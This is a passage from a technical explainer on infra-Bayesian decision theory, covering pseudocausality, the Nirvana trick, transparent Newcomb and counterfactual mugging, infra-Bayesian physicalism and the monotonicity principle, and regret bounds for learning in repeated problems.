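| One-box either way | $1,000,000 | $0 | Contradiction | $0 | $1,000,000 |
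| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Contradiction | $0 | Contradiction | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box either way | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent plans to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. Murphy predicts that the agent will two-box either way, so the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, getting $1,000. One-boxing on a full box would have proved the prediction false, but the agent never sees a full box.

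The two policies that two-box on an empty box tie at $1,000, and the other two tie at $0. The agent therefore two-boxes if the box is empty and has no preference about what to do if it is full. Yet if the predictor were correct, the two policies tied at $1,000 would earn different amounts: $1,000,000 for the one that one-boxes on a full box, and $1,000 for the other. A larger reward for exposing the prediction wouldn't help, because the agent has no chance of collecting it.

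Letting the agent break ties by what it would earn under a true prediction works here, but fails if the agent can take a guaranteed $2,000 instead of playing. Every policy of playing has a worst case of at most $1,000, so the agent takes the $2,000 and gives up the chance of $1,000,000.

### The condition on belief functions

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 condition, *pseudocausality*, identifies the hypotheses for which this can't happen. It compares the sets that a belief function Θ assigns to any two policies π and π′:

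if (λμ, b) is in Θ(π), and π′ could also produce every history to which μ gives positive probability, then (λμ, b) is in Θ(π′)

The reasoning is that an ordinary environment responds only to what the agent does. Suppose π and π′ differ only in situations that have probability zero under μ. They then act alike in every situation that arises, so an environment that produces μ when the agent follows π also produces it when the agent follows π′. Informally, what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations of probability zero.

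Perfect full-box transparent Newcomb violates pseudocausality. Under the policy "two-box either way", the belief function allows only one outcome, in which the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes. An agent that would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one could also produce that outcome, so pseudocausality requires the belief function to allow it under that agent's policy too. But under that policy the belief function allows only a full box and $1,000,000. Adding the missing outcome lowers the policy's worst case to $1,000, which brings back the tie.

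XOR blackmail meets the condition. If the agent's policy is to pay, it receives the letter and pays with probability 99%, a history that an agent that refuses could never produce. If its policy is to refuse, it receives the letter and refuses with probability 1%, a history that an agent that pays could never produce. Neither distribution is compatible with the other policy, so the condition doesn't require adding anything. A probability of 1% is enough because any incompatible history with positive probability makes the whole distribution incompatible.

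Counterfactual mugging meets the condition if the coin has any chance of landing heads, even one in a billion, because the agent might then be asked for the money and expose a false prediction. The problem fails the condition if the coin always lands tails and the predictor pays $10,000 to agents that would have paid on heads. An agent that would have paid could then get nothing and have no way to show that the predictor was wrong.

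Every causal hypothesis without Nirvana is pseudocausal, but the reverse isn't true, as counterfactual mugging with a fair coin shows.

### The condition on Newcombian problems

Gelb's 2025 definition applies to Newcombian problems, where ν is again the rule for the observations. A problem is pseudocausal if it has at least one optimal policy π* for which the following holds:

for every policy π, if π* could produce every history that has positive probability under ν when the agent follows π, then π is optimal too

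Pseudocausality prevents Murphy from increasing the agent's loss through a false prediction that the agent never contradicts. If the agent follows π*, Murphy may predict some other policy π. When π* could produce every history that results from this prediction, the agent never contradicts it and suffers the same loss as an agent that follows π. Pseudocausality requires π to be optimal too, so this loss is no greater than under a true prediction.

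In perfect full-box transparent Newcomb, the two optimal policies are those that one-box on a full box. One of them two-boxes on an empty box, so it could produce the only history that results from "two-box either way". The other one-boxes on an empty box, so it could produce the only history that results from "two-box if full, one-box if empty". Both policies that Murphy predicts are suboptimal, so both candidates for π* fail.

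In XOR blackmail, refusing is the only optimal policy. An agent that refuses cannot produce the history in which it receives the letter and pays, so the problem satisfies the pseudocausality condition.

The two definitions agree on these cases but not on all cases. In the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the best policy is to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one. Every other policy leads to a history in which the agent two-boxes on an empty box or one-boxes on a full one. The best policy could not produce either history, so the problem is pseudocausal by Gelb's definition.

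However, its belief function fails the 2020 condition. Under the best policy, the box is full and the agent takes both. An agent that two-boxes whether the box is full or empty could also produce that history, but the belief function's set for that agent contains only the history with an empty box. Adding the full-box history to that set would satisfy the condition and leave the worst case at $1,000. The false prediction that goes unexposed here would make the agent richer, so Murphy would not choose it.

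The payoffs determine whether such a prediction is harmless. Suppose a full box B holds a bill for $1,000,000 instead of a prize, and the predictor follows the same rule. The agent now wants the box to be empty, so it should two-box on an empty box. If Murphy predicts that it would one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one, the box is full. An agent that two-boxes either way then takes both boxes and loses $999,000 without contradicting the prediction, which is wrong only about the empty box. The altered problem fails Gelb's definition too.

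The 2020 condition does not include a loss function, so it has to exclude false predictions that would hurt the agent under some payoffs, even if they are harmless under the actual ones. If a problem has one distribution per policy and meets the 2020 condition, it also meets Gelb's definition under every loss function. Her definition is weaker, which suits its use in a theorem about when an agent that uses her model does well over many rounds.

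### Making a situation worse

Kosoy and Appel also describe the distinction less formally. Many Newcombian problems call for the agent to do something locally bad, meaning that it makes the agent's immediate situation worse. With a perfect predictor, it matters what the agent gets in return.

The theory gives the right answer when the agent makes a bad situation worse so that the situation never arises. In the empty-box version, for example, a false prediction could hurt the agent only by putting it in front of an empty box, where the agent would one-box and so expose the prediction as false.

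The theory fails if the agent instead makes a good situation worse so that the situation can arise, as in Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver. Paying $1,000 makes being safe in the city slightly worse, but only agents that would pay ever get there. If the driver wrongly predicts that the agent won't pay, she leaves it in the desert, and it never reaches the city, the only place where it could show that the prediction was false.

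(Counterfactual mugging fits neither description, since the agent gives up money on heads to gain money on tails. It is pseudocausal because the chance of heads doesn't depend on what the mugger predicts.)

This line doesn't match common intuitions about the cases. In Bomb, a policy of taking Left makes it almost impossible for the terrible situation to arise, even though taking Left makes that situation worse. If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, the infra-Bayesian agent takes Left for much the same reason as an FDT agent, a choice MacAskill finds absurd. Yet the theory gives no reason to pay a perfect driver, though many people find paying obviously right.

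Kosoy leans towards the view that nobody should expect an agent to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal. She would make pseudocausality part of what counts as a fair problem, a notion that MacAskill complained was undefined. She argues that success in a problem that isn't pseudocausal would require the agent to stick to its policy after an observation that its own hypothesis says can never happen. But a learning agent that sees such an observation should discard that hypothesis and act on its others.

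Her argument fits an agent that plans to two-box on a full box and then sees one. It is a weaker fit for an agent that plans to one-box, because that agent sees a full box whenever the prediction is true and has nothing to discard. But such an agent still has trouble learning how the predictor works. If it alternated between these two plans, the box would be full in some rounds and empty in others. A history contains only observations and actions, not plans, so the same history would fit a predictor who fills the box at random.

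### Letting the predictor err

The simplest repair is to suppose that the predictor sometimes makes a mistake. If she fills the box with some small probability ε even when she expects the agent to two-box on a full box, an agent that would one-box has some chance of proving her wrong. As before, any positive ε is enough if the Nirvana reward is infinite, while a finite reward may require a large ε or many rounds.

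Real predictors make mistakes, so this assumption is not very restrictive in practice, but the mistakes must be of the right kind. A predictor who errs only by leaving the box empty for agents that would one-box gives them no opportunity to expose her. Similarly, the driver must sometimes rescue people she expects not to pay.

The repair also doesn't extend to a perfect predictor. Kosoy and Appel tried to reach that case as a limit by considering all error rates above 0 and up to 1%, then adding the limit points that a closed set must contain. Suppose an agent would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one, and Murphy predicts two-boxing either way. At every positive error rate, the agent has some chance of Nirvana, so its expected utility is infinite. At an error rate of zero, its payoff is $1,000. If the limit is added to the set of environments, Murphy can choose this zero-error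 case, and the original failure returns.

Another option is to delete everything that involves Nirvana first, and then add the limits to each policy's set. The policy of one-boxing on a full box then gains the outcome it should have, a full box with certainty. But the policy of always two-boxing gains an empty box with certainty. The result isn't pseudocausal, because the first policy is compatible with that outcome but doesn't have it in its set.

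### Exploring with a record of intentions

Another repair keeps the predictor perfect and makes the agent explore. The agent always knows its intended policy, but in each round there is a small chance that a coin makes it do the opposite. The predictor knows how the coin landed, so in an exploration round she reverses her usual decision about filling the box. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention, rather than its action, differs from the intention written into the environment.

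Suppose the agent intends to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, but the predictor predicts that it would two-box either way.

1. In an ordinary round, the box is empty. The agent intends to two-box, as predicted, and gets $1,000.
2. In an exploration round, the predictor expects the coin to turn an intention to two-box into one-boxing, so she fills the box.
3. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box, but the coin makes it take both.
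4. Its intention to one-box contradicts the prediction, so it goes to Nirvana.

Whatever the prediction, the box is full in one kind of round and empty in the other, so any false prediction about the agent's intentions has some chance of being exposed. The predictor also foresees the agent's random deviations, whereas nobody foresaw them in Demski and Garrabrant's examples of exploration.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes acts against its own judgement. If it explores in 1% of rounds and the predictions are true, its intended policies have the following average payoffs.

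| Intended policy | Ordinary round | Exploration round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box either way | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-box either way | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

Exploration costs the best policy about $10,000 per round and changes what the agent should intend to do when it sees an empty box. An agent that intends to one-box when the box is full sees an empty box only when the coin is about to reverse its choice. It should therefore intend to take one box when it sees an empty one, so that the reversal makes it take both.

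Besides a history of observations and actions, the repair also requires the agent's intentions to be reliable and the hypothesis to be able to refer to them.

### Infinitesimal chances

The third repair changes the mathematics so that the limit of shrinking chances of Nirvana still counts as a chance of Nirvana. A *surmeasure* consists of an ordinary measure and a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive measure must be labelled "possible", but one with measure zero may have either label. Kosoy and Appel assign the infinitesimal value 0⁺ to a measure-zero history labelled "possible". They treat an infinitesimal chance of infinite reward as infinitely good, so Murphy avoids it.

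This solves perfect full-box transparent Newcomb. If Murphy predicts two-boxing either way, the box is empty with probability 1 and full with probability 0⁺. An agent that would one-box on a full box now has an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana under that prediction, so Murphy can no longer use it against the agent, whose worst case rises to $1,000,000. An agent that two-boxes either way never contradicts the prediction, so its worst case is still $1,000.

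To make the limits work, Kosoy and Appel also change the distance between two measures. The new distance is

max(d(m₁, m₂) + |b₁ − b₂|, γᵗ)

Here d is the usual distance between the measures m₁ and m₂, and b₁ and b₂ are the constants that go with them. The number γ is below 1, and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. (If there is no such history, the second term is zero.)

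If one environment gives the agent a chance ε of Nirvana in the first round and another gives it none, the usual distance between the results shrinks to zero as ε does, but the new distance never falls below γ. A sequence of ever smaller chances therefore no longer approaches no chance at all. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 1 shows that adding the limits required under this distance to the ordinary measures gives exactly the space of surmeasures.

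This repair works only with an infinite reward, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth nothing. It therefore does not work with the finite Nirvana that Kosoy and Appel prefer in principle, or in Gelb's version. The repair also makes the agent's choice depend on an event of probability zero, and no finite amount of experience could show whether such an event is possible.

### Adding and removing Nirvana

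Kosoy and Appel distinguish four kinds of hypothesis, all of which meet the nine basic conditions on belief functions.

| Hypothesis | Nirvana | Further condition | As a set of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Allowed | Causality | Ordinary environments |
| Pseudocausal | None | Pseudocausality | Ordinary environments, once Nirvana is added |
| Acausal | None | None | Needs infinitesimal chances of Nirvana |
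| Surcausal | Allowed, including at 0⁺ | Causality, for surmeasures | Environments with infinitesimal chances |

An *acausal* hypothesis may or may not satisfy pseudocausality, so every pseudocausal hypothesis is also acausal. Two theorems link the kinds of hypothesis without Nirvana to the kinds that may contain it. Both concern policy stubs. The sets that a belief function assigns to these stubs determine the rest of the function.

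To add Nirvana to the set for a given stub, one does the following.

1. Take every shorter plan that the stub extends, as well as the stub itself.
2. For each a-measure allowed under one of these plans, find the histories at which the plan runs out but the stub continues.
3. Extend each such history with the action that the stub prescribes, followed immediately by Nirvana.
4. Put all the results in one set and add their mixtures and limits.

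In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, a plan can leave open what to do on heads. One possibility under this plan is that the coin lands heads with probability 50%, and otherwise lands tails and the agent receives $10,000. For the policy of refusing, which extends the plan, Step 3 turns this possibility into one where the agent refuses on heads and goes to Nirvana, and receives $10,000 on tails. The same thing happens to an agent that refuses in an environment with "pay" written into it, so the procedure recovers the environments that were built by hand for the Nirvana trick.

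Theorem 3.1 states that this procedure turns every pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that deleting everything with a positive probability of Nirvana then gives back exactly the original. It also states that deleting Nirvana from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one.

Perfect full-box transparent Newcomb shows why the theorem needs pseudocausality. Under the plan "two-box if empty, undecided if full", one possibility is that the box is certainly empty and the agent takes both boxes. The plan specifies every action in that history, so step 3 adds no Nirvana. The possibility therefore passes unchanged into the set for the policy that one-boxes on a full box, where it doesn't belong, and deleting Nirvana afterwards doesn't remove it.

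Theorem 3.2 handles such cases with surmeasures. It follows the same procedure but marks as possible every Nirvana history created by extending the shorter plan, even if its probability is zero. In the example, the empty box now comes with an infinitesimal chance of a full box, in which case the agent one-boxes and goes to Nirvana. Deleting everything with a possible Nirvana history then removes the unwanted outcome. This procedure converts every acausal hypothesis into a surcausal one from which it can be recovered, and deleting Nirvana from any surcausal hypothesis leaves an acausal one.

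Proposition 4 shows that two hypotheses give every policy the same worst-case value under every utility function if and only if they are identical once Nirvana is deleted. Nirvana therefore has no effect of its own on what the agent chooses. Readers who find it artificial can delete it and work with belief functions directly, or put it back when they want to describe the agent as facing a set of environments.

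## From a description of the world to a choice

A belief function has to specify what would happen under each of the agent's policies. A description of the world from outside covers everything that happens, with the agent's action as one more event. It has no place for a different action, but the agent needs to know what would follow from each policy in order to decide. A later version of the infra-Bayesian theory, with fewer conditions on belief functions, gives conditions under which an agent can convert one kind of description into the other without losing information. Nirvana arises in the process without being added explicitly.

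### Four forms of a hypothesis

A hypothesis can describe the world from outside or from the agent's position, and either as whole histories or step by step. Counterfactual mugging with a fair coin can take all four forms. It involves two distributions over complete histories.

- In P, the coin lands heads and the agent pays $100, or it lands tails and the agent receives $10,000. Each has probability 1/2.
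- In R, the coin lands heads and the agent refuses, or it lands tails and the agent receives nothing. Again, each has probability 1/2.

| Form | What the hypothesis contains | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, all at once | A set of distributions over complete histories | P, R and their mixtures |
| Outside, step by step | A starting state and a rule for the next state | A hidden history, drawn from P or R, that unfolds one event at a time |
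| Agent's position, all at once | A belief function | P for the policy "pay", R for the policy "refuse" |
| Agent's position, step by step | A starting state and a rule that turns a state and an action into the next observation and state | The same hidden history, but the agent supplies the action |

The hidden history is a bookkeeping device that moves all the uncertainty to the start, so the rule only has to look up the next event.

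The agent can easily get from its own position to the outside by treating its policy as completely open and combining the sets for all policies into one. The opposite direction is harder, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the hidden history is "heads, pay" and the agent refuses. The rule has to accept any action, but this history doesn't specify what happens after a refusal.

### Where Nirvana comes from

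To find out what follows from a policy π, the agent restricts the outside description to histories in which it follows π.

1. It starts with the set D of distributions over complete histories, here P, R and their mixtures.
2. In each distribution, it keeps the histories that π could produce, with their probabilities unscaled.
3. It replaces every other history with a contradiction.
4. It takes the worst case over the results.

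The agent still needs a value for a contradiction, and worst-case evaluation supplies one. A contradiction leaves Murphy with an empty set of possibilities. If the agent merges two sets, the value of the merged set is the smaller of their two values. Merging a set with the empty set changes nothing, so the empty set can't be worth less than any other set. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, it is therefore worth 1, and on a scale without an upper limit, it is worth infinity. These are the finite and infinite versions of Nirvana. (For an agent that goes by the best case, the same reasoning gives a contradiction the lowest possible value, which is why punishment worked for such an agent.)

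On the scale from 0 to 1, the value of π is

min over μ in D of [Σ μ(h) · U(h) + μ(histories π could not produce) · 1]

where the sum runs over the histories h that π could produce. In counterfactual mugging, P and R give the same values as Murphy's two predictions did in Gelb's model, so paying is again worth $4,950 and refusing $0. This time, though, nobody wrote a policy into an environment or promised a reward for defying it.

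The restriction also completes the step-by-step form. If the agent's action matches the hidden history, the history advances by one event, and otherwise the result is a contradiction, much as in Gelb's model. If the contradiction is given its own state and the agent is made to value that state at 1, this model becomes the original Nirvana trick.

### Why the agent doesn't rescale

Bayesian conditioning would also delete the conflicting histories, but would then rescale the probabilities of the rest. The next table compares three ways of treating the deleted probability. It uses a scale on which losing $100 is worth 0, receiving nothing is worth about 0.0099, and receiving $10,000 is worth 1.

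| Deleted probability | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the rest to 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | Either |
| Count it as 0 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | Refuse |
| Count it as 1 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | Pay |

The first two methods go wrong because of R. An agent that pays conflicts with half of R. In the other half, the coin lands tails and the agent gets nothing. Rescaling makes that half certain, so Murphy can threaten the agent with it. Counting the deleted half as 0 makes the threat even worse.

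Suppose one distribution gives the agent's action a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. If deleted probability counts as 0, the second distribution can't be worth more than 0.2, so it tends to set the worst case. If deleted probability counts as 1, the second is worth at least 0.8, so the first usually sets the worst case. The agent's choice then depends mainly on the distributions under which its action was likely.

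Rescaling is harmless for a Bayesian who conditions on an observation, because it multiplies all her expected values by the same factor. An agent choosing a policy makes a separate restriction for each policy, so rescaling would multiply the policies' expected values by different factors and distort the comparison.

The rule also differs from the earlier update on observations. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent assigned the excluded branch the payoff it would have received there. When the agent's own policy excludes a history, it assigns that history the maximum payoff instead. The rationale is that an agent that has decided on a policy no longer cares what would have happened under another.

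After the restriction to paying, R is a weight of 0.5 on tails plus a fixed value of 0.5. On one reading, such a belief is partly a claim about reality and partly a claim about which parts of reality the agent cares about. Expected utility depends only on weights multiplied by utilities, so we can't tell from the agent's choices whether a weight of 0.5 is a probability or a degree of concern. This reading makes it less strange that the weights needn't add up to 1, and it also means that observed frequencies alone can't show whether a belief is correct.

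### An agent that predicts itself

Assigning the maximum value to contradictions has a side effect, which appears in a variant of the cosmic-ray problem. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but either is worth 0 if a cosmic ray caused it. The agent can describe its situation in three ways.

| Description from outside | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left 99.9%, right because of a ray 0.1% | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
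| Two distributions: left for certain, or right because of a ray for certain | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: the intended direction 99.9%, the opposite one because of a ray 0.1% | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

The second and third rows are sensible, because going right causes the ray in the second and a ray is a rare accident in the third. In the first row, the agent goes right only because it was nearly certain that it wouldn't. An evidential agent with the same beliefs would go left for fear of the ray, so the restriction avoids that mistake. But the restriction could equally lead an agent to take a disastrous action that it thought it would never take.

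The remedy is for the agent not to assign a fixed probability to its own policy. If the set contains even one distribution in which the agent is likely to commit the disastrous act, that distribution includes the consequences, and the act no longer looks attractive. A prior over several hypotheses helps too. If a hypothesis with a weight of 10% makes the act improbable, while the other 90% includes the possibility that the agent commits it with terrible results, the act is worth at most about 0.1. If the reward were infinite, the other 90% could not offset it.

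The derivation partly answers the charge that Nirvana is arbitrary, because it explains why defying a prediction brings a reward, why the reward is the maximum, and why it comes at the moment of defiance. But it doesn't explain why the prediction should match the policy. Suppose D also contained a distribution in which the agent pays on heads and gets nothing on tails. Paying would then have a worst case of −$50, and the agent would refuse. The restriction can't exclude that distribution, because an agent that pays is consistent with it. Whoever writes D has to leave it out, just as whoever wrote the rule e for the Nirvana trick had to let the prediction depend on the policy.

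### What survives the translation

The labels "causal", "pseudocausal" and "acausal" now also indicate how much an outside description must record for the agent to recover its belief function.

| Belief function | What each possible world records | How the choice makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A response to every possible action | The agent's actions determine the responses it gets |
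| Pseudocausal | One complete history | The agent's actions contradict some histories |
| Acausal | One complete history, labelled with a policy | The policy contradicts every world with a different label |

To test whether information is lost, the agent combines its sets for all policies into an outside description, then extracts the consequences of each policy again. No information is lost if this recovers the original belief function. With labelled histories, the recovery works for any belief function. Without labels, it fails for transparent Newcomb in the full-box version with a perfect predictor, because the restriction doesn't rule out a false prediction that the agent never gets a chance to disprove. A label would show that the history with the empty box belongs to a different policy.

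A matching result holds for step-by-step models from the agent's position. If each step gives only sets of ordinary probability distributions, the model produces a causal belief function. If a step may also end in a contradiction, the belief function is still pseudocausal. A model can produce a belief function that isn't pseudocausal only if the agent's policy restricts the starting state before the first step. A model in which the agent affects the world only through its actions therefore can't represent perfect full-box transparent Newcomb.

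The utility scale also matters here. With infinite contradictions, counterfactual mugging survives the round trip without labels, because R conflicts with paying and so disappears from the set for "pay". On a scale from 0 to 1, half of R remains in that set. This does no harm with the actual payoffs, but if both outcomes in P were worth 1 and receiving nothing on tails were worth 0, it would lower the value of paying from 1 to 0.5.

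A weaker condition measures how much room this leaves. For every two policies π and π′, and every distribution μ in Θ(π), it requires

μ(histories π′ could not produce) ≥ x · (distance from μ to Θ(π′))

The distance is the share of probability that must be moved to turn μ into the nearest member of Θ(π′). The left-hand side is the chance of exposing a false prediction, and the right-hand side measures how much the false prediction changes. If the condition holds and every ordinary outcome is worth between 0 and x, dropping the labels does not change the value of any policy.

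In counterfactual mugging, the chance of exposure is 1/2 and the distance is 1. This means x can be 1/2, so a contradiction worth twice the best ordinary outcome is enough, whatever the payoffs are. In full-box transparent Newcomb with a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of exposure can be as low as 0.01 while the distance is 0.99, so x is 1/99. With a best prize of $1,001,000, a contradiction would have to be worth about $99.1 million, close to the $98.9 million calculated earlier for a single policy.

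### The agent's own program

Even the outside forms above describe the world through one agent's actions and observations, which the laws of physics don't mention. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), point out that such an agent needs *bridge rules* to connect physical states with what it sees and does. These rules complicate every hypothesis and give the observer a special status. For example, the agent finds it easy to suppose that physics will change when its camera goes black, although covering the camera shouldn't affect it.

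Physicalist hypotheses are instead joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, one of which is the agent's own. An operation called the *bridge transform* determines which programs the universe is running, based on whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 90% if a program outputs 1, and with probability 20% if it outputs 0. Both cases give at least 20% to "on" and at least 10% to "off", so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 30%. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the universe has computed 7 × 9 if 63 is the only answer consistent with its physical history, as when someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator.

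To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform, keeps only the worlds in which its own program outputs what the policy prescribes, and takes the worst expected loss over what remains. This is the same restriction as before, except that it applies to facts about a program instead of the agent's own histories. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the result as functional decision theory. The method would fail with a single distribution instead of a set, because roughly every program would count as running and most policies would lead to a contradiction.

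In Kosoy and Appel's definition, a policy constrains what the program does only on real histories, meaning those for which the universe has run the program on every earlier stage. If the restriction applied to every input the program could receive, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with fake memories, and an agent can't learn if it can't trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they have only one result in its favour.

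The bridge transform offers an answer to MacAskill's complaint that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs, but the answer depends on the hypothesis. If a hypothesis includes the claim that a program has a certain output, the bridge transform always counts that output as a physical fact, even though it may only reflect what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel see some hope of an objective standard but leave the question open.

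For causal hypotheses, a selfish agent (one that cares only about its own experiences) provably gives each policy the same value as before, as long as nothing else runs its program. For pseudocausal hypotheses, the values can differ. A predictor that simulates the agent in a situation that never arises is still running the agent's program, so a selfish agent may count the simulation's losses as its own.

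### The monotonicity principle

Physicalism also restricts what an agent can want. The bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal more programs running. Murphy can therefore suppose that any program is running. If the agent dislikes a program, Murphy supposes that the universe is already running it, so the agent has no reason to avoid running it. If the agent likes a program, Murphy supposes that nothing runs it unless the agent makes sure it runs. The agent therefore acts as if running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*.

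For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself never do harm, since only the best-off copy counts. Two agents also can't have exactly opposed preferences. If they did, anything that helped one would hurt the other, so running more programs, which never hurts either of them, could never help either of them.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) shows how badly this fits ordinary morality. An agent is offered an ice cream for a child if it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. Suppose the harm of torturing exact copies of someone grows more slowly than their number, say as its square root. Torturing the first copy then adds 1 to the harm, but torturing one more on top of a million adds only 0.0005. Murphy can fill the unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, with any number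 of tortured copies of this victim, but has no reason to put ice creams there. The agent therefore accepts the offer. An ordinary Bayesian might also suspect that the universe hides many copies of everything, but would have no reason to expect more torture than ice cream, and would decline.

The essay treats this as a problem for infra-Bayesian theory in general. A commenter replies that it arises only if the hypothesis allows anything at all to be running somewhere. That seems right, because an agent could have separate hypotheses about the insides of quarks and a prior over them, as with the meteor earlier. But this defence doesn't work for physicalism, because its bridge transform always allows for more programs to be running. Kosoy and Appel want this property so that a more detailed description of the world only ever narrows the agent's beliefs. The commenter conjectures that learning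 depends on it, but concedes that nobody knows whether it does.

Kosoy and Appel consider four responses. They find it most plausible that humans, who can imagine worlds worse than nothing, aren't perfect physicalists. The formalism may also be wrong, or agents may never be certain that death is the end, so that an apparent preference for death reflects hope of something better. The fourth response is to accept the principle. In her own review of the work a year later, Kosoy calls the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection and says that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

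*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows, so Murphy can no longer add programs at will, and the agent can have a reason not to run one. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but expected it to harm learning, because a more detailed description of the same world might no longer narrow the agent's beliefs.

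## Learning in repeated problems, and the first experiments

Most of the results so far assume that the agent already has the right hypothesis. When the agent has to learn the hypothesis from repeated problems, Kosoy and Appel judge the agent by its regret.

### Regret and learnability

For a belief function Θ and a utility function U, the *regret* of a policy π is

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of E_Θ(π*)(U) − E_Θ(π)(U)

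Both terms are worst-case values, so regret is the guaranteed value an agent gives up by not knowing from the start that Θ is true.

Finding out which hypothesis is true takes time, so the definition of learning considers more and more patient agents. Let U_γ be the discounted total of the rewards, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round totals 1. A family of hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … is *learnable* if there is a policy π_γ for each γ such that, for every i,

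R(π_γ, Θᵢ, U_γ) → 0 as γ → 1

The policy may depend on γ but not on i, because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

Some families aren't learnable. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons in the first round. Under one hypothesis, the left button brings a reward of 1 in every later round and the right button brings 0. Under the other hypothesis, the rewards are swapped. Whichever button the agent presses, its regret is close to 1 under one of the two hypotheses, and being more patient doesn't reduce it. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this a *trap*.

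Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent can learn any learnable family by putting a prior on it that gives every hypothesis some weight, and following the policy that is best under that prior. This policy has the lowest average regret, weighted by the prior, so its average is no higher than that of a policy that learns the family, which goes to zero. Since no regret is negative, each hypothesis's regret is at most the average divided by its weight, so it goes to zero too. If the average is 0.0001, for instance, a hypothesis with a weight of 1% has a regret of at most 0.01.

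Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of the world. If one true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.5 per round and a more detailed one guarantees 0.8, a patient learner gets at least about 0.8.

### The convergence theorem

In Gelb's model, where acting against a prediction leads to a contradiction, Murphy may pick a new prediction in each round. Gelb proves that if a problem is pseudocausal (roughly, if every harmful false prediction can be exposed), the lowest loss in the repeated model approaches the lowest loss in the original problem as γ approaches 1. Any family of policies whose regret in the model vanishes also becomes optimal for the original problem.

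Call the lowest loss in one round of the original problem L*. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Murphy can always predict correctly, so the loss in the model is never below L*.
2. Let the agent follow the policy π* from the definition of pseudocausality in every round. If it is certain not to contradict some prediction, that prediction costs it at most L*.
3. Every prediction that costs more than L* therefore has some chance of leading to a contradiction. Only finitely many predictions matter, so there is a number α below 1 such that the agent gets through a round with a harmful prediction with probability at most α.
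4. If Murphy makes m harmful predictions, the probability that no contradiction occurs is at most α^m. The total loss can't be higher than that.
5. The harmful predictions do the most damage if they come first and each costs 1. The loss is then at most 1 − γ^m + γ^m L*.

Both limits constrain Murphy. The first is tiny when m is large, and the second is close to L* when m is small and the agent is patient. For example, if α = 0.9 and L* = 0, the loss is at most about 0.03 when γ = 0.999 and about 0.0007 when γ = 0.99999, whatever m Murphy chooses.

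The second half of the theorem follows from step 1. A policy's real loss is never higher than its loss in the model, so a policy that does nearly as well as possible in the model does at least that well against the real predictor.

The theorem compares the model with the problem it describes. It doesn't show that a learner's whole family of hypotheses is free of traps, and that family must still include the right model.

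### How many false predictions Murphy can afford

The full-box version of transparent Newcomb illustrates the theorem once the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose her only mistake is that when she should leave box B empty, she fills it with probability ε. The loss is 0 for a payoff of $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and about 0.999 for $1,000.

If the agent plans to one-box only when the box is full, Murphy can again predict that it will two-box either way. With probability 1 − ε, the agent doesn't contradict this prediction and gets $1,000. Otherwise, the whole history disappears, including the losses from earlier rounds.

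If Murphy makes this false prediction in k of n rounds and predicts correctly in the others, the mean loss per round is

(1 − ε)^k · [0.999k + 0.001(n − k)] / n

Each extra false prediction adds almost 1 to the bracket but multiplies the total by 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, k · 0.9^k reaches its maximum of about 3.49 at k = 9 and k = 10. The next table also includes the small losses from the other rounds.

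| Rounds | Murphy's best number of false predictions | Mean loss, one-box if full and two-box if empty | Mean loss, always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.899 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

In a single round the two policies tie, but with two or more rounds the agent does better by one-boxing when the box is full. Between ten rounds and a few hundred, the mean loss is about 3.5/n, where n is the number of rounds. After about 9,000 rounds, the small losses under true predictions add up to so much that Murphy no longer risks losing them to a contradiction, so he always predicts correctly.

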